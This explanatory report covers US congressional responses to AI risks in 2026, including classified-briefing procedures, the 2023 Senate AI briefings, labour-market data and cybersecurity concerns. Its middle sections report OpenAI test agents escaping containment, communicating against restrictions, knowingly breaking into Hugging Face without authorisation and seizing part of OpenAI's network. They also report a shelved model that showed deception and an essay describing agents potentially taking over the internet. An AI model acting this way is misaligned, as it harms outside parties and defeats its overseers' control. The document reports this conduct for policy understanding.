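# Bipartisan concern about AI risks in the US Congress and the calls for classified briefings

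## How Congress obtains secret information about AI

In 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress pressed the Trump administration to tell them, in secret if necessary, how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) had become and what the government was doing about it. Most of their questions were about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models.

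Officials keep what they know about AI models secret when it bears on cyberattacks, weapons or the plans of foreign governments. A lawmaker's access to this information depends on rules much older than AI, and a committee chair from the majority party has very different access from a member of the minority.

### Who controls the secrets

The executive branch decides what is secret. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says that the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials designated by the president may classify information if they have reason to expect that its unauthorised release would damage national security. They label it "confidential" if they expect damage, "secret" if they expect serious damage and "top secret" if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They may not classify information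 to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced, or controls it. A company's results from testing its own model may therefore fall outside the classification system, and its executives may be free to tell a senator informally what an official with the same finding could discuss only in a secure room.

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, which is an agency's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified material. They are exempt because the Constitution sets the qualifications for serving in Congress, and only an amendment could add a clearance requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). By tradition, the executive branch presumes that elected members are trustworthy.

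That presumption meets only one of the two requirements for members. To see a particular secret, they must also have a "need to know" it for official work. A member can argue that the office itself creates that need, but the executive branch has maintained that the final decision is its own. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) adds that, in practice, access follows committee assignments, which party leaders control. A senator on the Intelligence Committee routinely hears a great deal of secret information, while a senator on the Agriculture Committee may have to ask for it.

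Analysts at the Congressional Research Service conclude that classification by itself is probably not a legal ground for withholding information from Congress as an institution. The executive order on classification contains no instructions about disclosure to Congress, and the analysts found no other law that restricts it. Officials can still raise practical concerns about leaks and storage, and committees often negotiate over these, for instance by agreeing to read documents at the agency or accept redactions.

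Congressional aides have a harder time getting classified information than the members they work for. They need security clearances, which are limited in number, and must sign nondisclosure agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) puts the limit at two cleared aides in the personal office of each House member and senator. Senators on a few committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Relations, are allowed a third. Those on the Commerce Committee, whose responsibilities include science and technology policy, are not, though a party leader can waive the limit. Aides in a House member's personal office cannot hold the clearance needed for sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence sources and methods.

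Classified conversations also need a suitable place. The government certifies secured rooms, officially called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), for storing and discussing classified material so that nobody outside can overhear or copy it. Senators may never discuss anything above the "secret" level in their own offices, and Senate policy forbids classified conversations on open phone lines.

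### The forms a briefing can take

News reports tend to call all of these sessions "briefings", or "closed-door briefings", which hides large differences in who hears what.

| Form | Who speaks | Who attends | What they may repeat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-senators briefing | Senior officials, sometimes outside experts | All 100 senators, by invitation | Nothing classified; if the session is unclassified, most of it |
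| Committee briefing | Officials whose work the committee oversees | The committee's members and its cleared staff; other members by permission | Nothing classified, and committee rules may add limits |
| Staff-level briefing | Usually specialists or less senior officials | Aides, who need clearances if the matter is classified | Cleared aides may inform their own member in a suitable room, but not the public |
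| Closed but unclassified briefing | Officials, company employees or outside experts | Whomever the organiser invites | Whatever the speakers have not asked them to keep in confidence |
| Written answer with a classified annex | Officials, on paper | Anyone may read the letter; only members and cleared staff may read the annex | The whole letter, nothing secret from the annex |

Any member can ask for any of these, but some members are better able to arrange them. The Senate majority leader sets the chamber's schedule, can choose a time when most senators are free, and invites officials on behalf of the majority party. No rule requires the officials to accept, but they have reason to stay on good terms with the person who decides when the Senate votes on their nominees and budgets.

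Committee chairs, who also come from the majority, control committee briefings. The Congressional Research Service reports that the chair of the House Intelligence Committee decides whether a member from outside the panel may attend a closed session, after consulting the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The outside member may receive all of the information, part of it, a summary or nothing. The committee also decides whether that member may take notes or bring an aide with a security clearance. The House Armed Services Committee is more open. Its rules give access to any House member who asks and has a need to know.

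In both chambers, requests for committee staff clearances must come from the chair. Aides to the minority therefore depend on a chair from the other party for the clearance they need to attend classified staff-level briefings.

The executive branch can also limit which members of Congress it informs. For some covert operations, the president may notify only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. For other very sensitive intelligence work, officials sometimes tell only the four intelligence committee leaders.

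Members of the minority party have the most freedom to seek information when it is least secret. A closed but unclassified briefing requires only a willing speaker and a room, so any senator can hold one, and any member can request a written answer by letter. If the answer has a classified annex, the member can give the letter to the press immediately, while the annex goes into a safe. Senators may not keep top secret papers in their own offices, and when the Senate Intelligence Committee gives classified material to a senator outside the committee, it records what it sent and to whom.

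### Requests and duties

Most of the calls for AI briefings in 2026 were requests, and a request from a single member creates no obligation. The Department of Justice's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight of the Executive* states that only a chamber, a committee or subcommittee, or its chair can exercise the constitutional power of oversight. Other members, including ranking members, may ask for information, and the executive branch may respond "at its discretion". This is the executive branch's reading of its own obligations and may be self-serving, but Congress's researchers agree on the central point. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) confirms that ranking members and ordinary members cannot open official hearings or investigations, or issue subpoenas, and can only seek voluntary cooperation.

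A committee chair's letter is also a request, but the chair can follow it with hearings, investigations and, as a last resort, a subpoena. The Senate minority has some say over subpoenas, since most Senate committees require the ranking member's consent before a chair issues one.

Officials also have a legal duty to give Congress some information whether or not anyone asks for it. The main example is in sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the US Code. The president must ensure that the two intelligence committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved have a matching duty. The statute gives them some discretion, because they are to act with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

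This duty is owed only to two committees, and it covers what intelligence agencies do. If a spy agency uses a frontier model or collects intelligence on a Chinese one, the committees should hear about it. A test that the Commerce Department runs on an American company's model is much harder to describe as an intelligence activity. Much of what lawmakers wanted to know in 2026 seems to fall outside the duty, which helps explain why they were writing letters.

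A minority of members might also get information through an unusual law. It says agencies "shall" supply information within the committee's jurisdiction at the request of any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, or any seven members of the House Oversight Committee. It is unsettled whether a court would enforce such a request. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the members could at least sue, but they dropped the case while the Supreme Court was reviewing it, and the Supreme Court had the ruling vacated. Since 2023 the House has also required that its committee's chair be one of the seven, so the law is now of little use to the minority there, but the Senate version has no such condition.

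Senators in the minority can also threaten to delay bills until officials provide the information they want. Debate on most bills can continue without limit unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so a majority party with fewer than 60 seats usually needs votes from the other side.

### The Senate's AI briefings of 2023

The Senate held its first classified briefing on AI on 11 July 2023, under President Joe Biden. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, had outlined a series of three briefings in early June in a letter to all senators, written with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. According to Axios's summary of the letter, one session would cover where AI stood, another how the United States could keep its lead, and another how the American military and its adversaries were using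 the technology. Only the military session was to be classified.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a floor speech on 13 June, Schumer (2023) announced that the first session would take place that day. It was unclassified, and nearly 70 senators attended. The organisers then moved the classified session from third to second. Fox News reported in *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* that all 100 senators were invited, and Schumer's letter promised that the session would cover how the government was using AI to protect the country and what its adversaries were doing with AI. The session was scheduled for 3 p.m. in a SCIF, a secure facility, at the Capitol, according to Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday*.

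Five officials spoke, and Schumer thanked them by name the next day in the Congressional Record (2023): Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense; Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office; Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery; and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Schumer put attendance at roughly 70, while Rounds, who had helped organise the session, told Fox News (2023) that 59 senators came.

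Schumer called the session a "candid wake-up call" and said it had shown the need for guardrails, which in this debate usually means binding limits or duties on AI developers, such as testing, reporting or shutdown powers. He argued that a company that adopted guardrails alone would come under pressure to drop them as soon as a competitor refused to adopt them, so only government could bind all the companies. He expected Congress to act within months, but it did not.

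Other senators spoke to reporters as they left, and The Hill collected many of their reactions in *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that AI had extraordinary potential to improve people's lives, then added, "If it doesn't kill us first." Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, left "more concerned than ever" and thought the Senate had to legislate, but saw no agreement between the parties on how. Marco Rubio of Florida, then the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, did not oppose regulation but doubted that American rules could stop another country from building what they prohibited. He also said he did not yet know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be regulating. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, worried about stifling the technology. Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, described the session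 as a broad introduction and asked his colleagues not to overreact.

The senators who spoke to Fox News sounded calmer and talked mainly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, felt good about where the United States stood. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he came out with a more detailed sense of what each country could do, but no more worried. Rounds thought the briefing had shown some colleagues how deeply AI was already embedded in American defences.

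The split did not follow party lines, which Heinrich described at the time as an opportunity. It is also hard for outsiders to interpret, because Coons and Ernst sat through the same presentation and neither could point to a fact from it that would explain why one left alarmed and the other reassured. In 2023 the officials mostly explained how governments used AI, while the 2026 requests were about what the companies' own models might do.

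Schumer's earlier request was also easier because he led the majority and was asking an administration of his own party. When he sought a briefing again in 2026, he led the minority and a Republican was president.

### What secrecy costs

The third session, on 26 July 2023, was unclassified, which makes it a useful comparison. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, Schumer listed speakers from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who were to discuss where AI was heading. The Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023) shows that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, described the discussion freely afterwards, mentioning the benefits of AI, its variety and the need to invest. After the classified session, Gary Peters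 of Michigan, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, told Fox News that it had been very informative, but he did not go into detail.

Peters had little choice. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, but the Senate Ethics Committee can investigate a member who leaks material from the Intelligence Committee. Members may act on what they have learned by drafting a bill or changing a vote, but they cannot use it to persuade anyone who did not attend the briefing. In July 2023, that included at least 30 senators and every voter. Coons could say that the Senate needed to legislate, but he had to make the case from public evidence. Any senator who found the briefing reassuring also had to argue from public evidence.

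Members of Congress rely on aides to sift and explain information. In *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that aides often lack the clearances their work requires, which weakens both legislation and oversight. A House member who hears about intelligence sources and methods may not discuss them with anyone in the member's personal office, including the aide writing the member's AI bill.

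Asking for a written answer can reduce these drawbacks if officials put everything they safely can in the public letter and only the rest in the annex. Officials decide how to divide the material between the two.

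## The events of 2026 that alarmed lawmakers

Lawmakers who asked for classified briefings in 2026 were mostly reacting to public information. That year, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, described behaviour in their own models that worried members of both parties. Some of the companies' employees then made predictions that went much further than the test results.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

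On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less careful about who used their models.

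The flaws that Anthropic described in detail are well established, since software maintainers have fixed them. Outsiders could not check the total in April because, for many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a coded fingerprint and withheld the details until a fix was ready. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

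Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered up to $100 million of free use and set a price for use beyond that. The company was also discussing the model with federal officials, and Congress heard about it in private company briefings.

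### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products. It had tried to keep the models off the internet and to stop the agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on a computer) from communicating with each other.

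The agents got past both restrictions. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of part of OpenAI's research network. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the attack.

No person told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to pass the hacking test and were stuck on it. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that breaking into an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then went ahead. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but said it did not affect its customers' data or its products.

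Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

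OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they had marked, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation covered mainly a single week and did not extend to the later break-in to OpenAI's own network or the accuracy of OpenAI's report. The two reports agree on the main facts, but both depend on records that OpenAI held.

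OpenAI performed worst on detection. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's discovery was, and the tests resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had got back online.

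Some members of Congress responded within two days of the July disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on 23 July that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that it had been too passive about the attack. According to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, they also thought it had overstepped in June by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models. Fifteen state attorneys general also sent OpenAI questions.

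### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted his post alongside replies from two senior Anthropic researchers.

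Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that they were among several current and former employees who spoke out that day.

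Earlier warnings from company staff had drawn a narrower response in Congress, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). This time, members who rarely spoke forcefully about AI joined in. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and invited senators to a private briefing by outside experts. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore AI, but also that "we need AI to flourish".

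Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, mentioned a bill on "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon did not prompt that bill, since Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and they planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centres.

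Two senators wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and their letters became public on 10 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent the company 16 questions, called its handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. He also overstated a forecast when he wrote that three Anthropic researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Of the three posts that VandeHei and Allen quoted, only Hubinger's gave a figure.

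Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI told both senators that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for slower development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. If this continues, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei accepted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage,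 but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking for a halt. Anthropic would immediately give such evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

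*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed and promised outside evaluators similar access. So did Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer and sells Anthropic data centre capacity. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote in a post quoted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Associated Press, 2026). He wanted the government to help with international coordination. President Trump rejected the calls for new limits two days after the essay appeared.

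The agreement between competitors was unusual, but it let each company judge its own pace. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) pointed to other forces still pushing the industry to go faster.

### A shelved model and a second round of warnings

In August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

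Giving up a product launch is costly, so it is better evidence of real concern than a post on X. It also suggests that internal testing can catch a problem before it reaches the public. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to disclose. And the delay was fairly short, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

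Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California. It alleged that the Hugging Face attack broke the state's computer-access law and sought an injunction rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

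On 24 November, Axios reported on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with them. According to the summary in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), recent advances had made employees doubt whether their companies could safely release future frontier models, and researchers had not found technical ways to control the most advanced ones. Some thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. By the following day, several Democratic senators had demanded action. The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the worry as one person's grievance, but readers cannot tell how senior the sources were or how many held each view.

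### Incidents, forecasts and the charge of hype

The Hugging Face attack was the largest known incident of its kind, but not the only one. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Lawmakers therefore have evidence for saying that AI agents sometimes escape their developers' control.

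Amodei's scenario would come true only if agents' abilities kept growing quickly while their alignment and the defences around them failed to keep up. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its tests, which makes the scenario less likely at OpenAI. But it also expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Those developers may not all take the same precautions.

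Hubinger's 10% figure for extinction within a decade was a personal estimate, and no test result produces such a number. VandeHei and Allen urged members of Congress to take the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

Critics say companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only the largest could afford. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The charge has some basis. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. An established developer could absorb the costs of such a law more easily than a small rival.

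Self-interest explains the executives' statements better than those of Coxon, who gave up his equity to speak out. VandeHei and Allen also reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. But the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker thought Congress needed a better grip on AI and supported a select committee.

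Contrary to the critics, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

Part of this dispute depends on facts that outsiders lack, because company employees work with unreleased models. Officials who have tested those models could tell Congress what the models can do now and how well their safeguards work, but even a classified briefing could not confirm a forecast about the next ten years.

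## The dangers lawmakers name, from lost jobs to loss of control

Most of what members of Congress wrote about AI in 2025 and 2026 concerned dangers nearer and easier to describe than the human extinction Coxon and Hubinger warned of. They feared that AI would take jobs, help hackers disable hospitals and power grids, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, escape its developers' control, or end up in the hands of the Chinese government. Members of both parties have raised each of these dangers. The evidence for them varies widely, as does the share of it that the government keeps secret.

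### Jobs, and how to count them

An employer who can give a task to software may lay off the person who did it or not replace them after they leave. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act to track both. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforces to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Senator Warner's office. Employers would report layoffs, unfilled posts, and any hiring or retraining that resulted from AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*.

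Hawley said experts projected unemployment of up to 10–20% within five years. The range matches a forecast Amodei made in May 2025, so it is probably one AI executive's guess rather than an estimate by labour economists. Warner made the more modest argument that Congress needs good data before it can make good policy.

Good data on layoffs caused by AI may be hard to get from employers. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) reported two counts that are difficult to reconcile. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in 2026 through November. That was 21% of all cuts, and more than twice the number attributed to AI by the same point in 2025. But since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on their legally required mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason,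 and in the first year none of them said it was.

Some executives may publicly attribute layoffs to AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may leave it off an official form to avoid attention. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until employers have clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The Hawley-Warner bill would have the same problem unless the Labor Department defined when a layoff is due to AI.

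Another bipartisan bill depends less on employers' explanations, though it does include a disclosure rule for mass layoffs like New York's. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, want federal surveys to ask how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most. Their AI Workforce PREPARE Act would also make the Labor Department track how workers move between affected jobs, as Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). In March 2026, Warner and other senators asked, without waiting for a law, that the government's monthly survey of employers record how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI (letter from Senator Warner's office, 2026).

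### How Sanders's staff arrived at 97 million jobs

Sanders is the ranking member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. In October 2025, his minority staff on the committee warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, more than half of all jobs in the country.

The staff began with O*NET, a federally funded catalogue of occupations. It had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to classify each task by whether any technology, from a language model to a robot, could do it within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly, or fully.

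They then combined the ratings into an automation score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each score into a share of workers who would lose their jobs, multiplied that share by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results:

total jobs lost = Σ (Eᵢ × dᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the number of people employed in occupation i, and dᵢ is the share of them technology would displace. That share was 89% for fast food and counter workers (3.3 million jobs) and 40% for registered nurses (1.3 million jobs).

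The weakest step is converting tasks to jobs. If software took over 40% of the work that nurses do, a hospital might dismiss 40% of its nurses, but it might instead treat more patients or let nurses spend longer with each one. The staff did not explain how they turned scores into job losses, although the total depends on it. The ratings are also doubtful, because they are one model's estimates about the technology of 2035 and the staff described no test of them against human judgement or past automation.

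The method also leaves out most of the economics. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that it takes little account of what new technology costs a firm or how firms rearrange tasks among their workers. In *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025), he also cited several studies in which AI tools helped the weakest workers most. The technology-policy think tank ITIF pointed out in *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025) that the total counts only lost jobs. When automation makes a product cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.

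Some of the critics' other points are weaker. ITIF wrongly wrote that the staff had used an O*NET ranking of task complexity and assumed that simpler tasks would be automated first. Rinehart compared the 97 million with the 480 to 720 million jobs that normally end in a decade. But most people who leave a job move to another, and employers usually fill the vacancy, whereas the staff were describing positions that would disappear.

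ITIF had a better example in a forecast from about a decade ago, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne also rated occupations by how easily machines could do them and predicted the loss of 47% of jobs. According to ITIF, they considered insurance underwriters the most at risk, but the number of underwriters rose by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021.

Sanders's staff acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen, and called their result "one potential future" in which companies pursue automation aggressively. The result is best read as GPT-4.1's rough estimate of how much work machines might eventually do.

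### What has happened to jobs so far

National unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics report *The Employment Situation* (2026). If AI were already putting people out of work on the scale that Hawley or Sanders described, the rate should have risen.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026, found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in "exposed" occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI can do, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The main cause was that companies hired fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human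 work rather than assisting it.

The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms, and when they accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. It shrank when they accounted for education. Some of it began before generative AI, and it was larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They therefore presented it as an early warning rather than proof that AI was responsible.

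In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Federal Reserve economist Kaymak (2026) found a similar pattern in how people move in and out of unemployment. He concluded that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster than before.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It examined unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, when any effect should have been easiest to see. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change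 the result.

Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed. Hiring in exposed occupations can therefore shrink without raising graduate unemployment. This is less dramatic than mass unemployment, but the graduate can still lose years of experience and pay. At Banks's Senate hearing on the jobs-data bill in July, Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, said the greatest long-term risk was that workers would lose the career paths through which they gain experience.

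Economists still disagree about how much of the hiring slowdown is due to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to *Research on AI and the labor market* by Brookings, a think tank. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better than AI did. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their October 2026 analysis also found no clear effect on employment, EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

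*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gave a more worrying total. It estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and Irwin and Brown accepted that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

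AI has probably begun to make it harder for young people to enter some professions, but it has not yet caused broad unemployment. Hawley's and Sanders's forecasts extend to 2030 and 2035, so the current figures do not refute them but offer little support for them.

Democrats have gone further than Republicans in preparing for the worse outcome. In October, Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and let them last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) lists only Democrats as co-sponsors. Senators from both parties want to count lost jobs, but they have not agreed on who should pay for the losses.

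None of this evidence is classified. Payroll companies and employers may keep their records private, but Congress can get better figures by funding surveys and requiring reports. A classified briefing could help only indirectly, if members learned from it what unreleased models can do.

### Cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and water systems

Lawmakers fear that AI will help attackers exploit software flaws before defenders can fix them. A flaw is most dangerous after an attacker finds it and before users install a fix. AI can shorten the search for flaws from months to hours, but fixing them can still be slow. A small water utility may keep using an old control system, and hospitals and power companies find it hard to switch off equipment for repairs.

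In May 2026, Republican Bob Latta of Ohio and Democrat Doris Matsui of California described this fear in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed it, an unusually even split. Its main example was Anthropic's Mythos (Representative Latta's office, 2026). When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found still had no fix. The signatories accepted that AI could also help defenders, but doubted that people could check and repair so many flaws, and distribute the fixes, quickly enough. They singled out infrastructure with old systems and few security staff.

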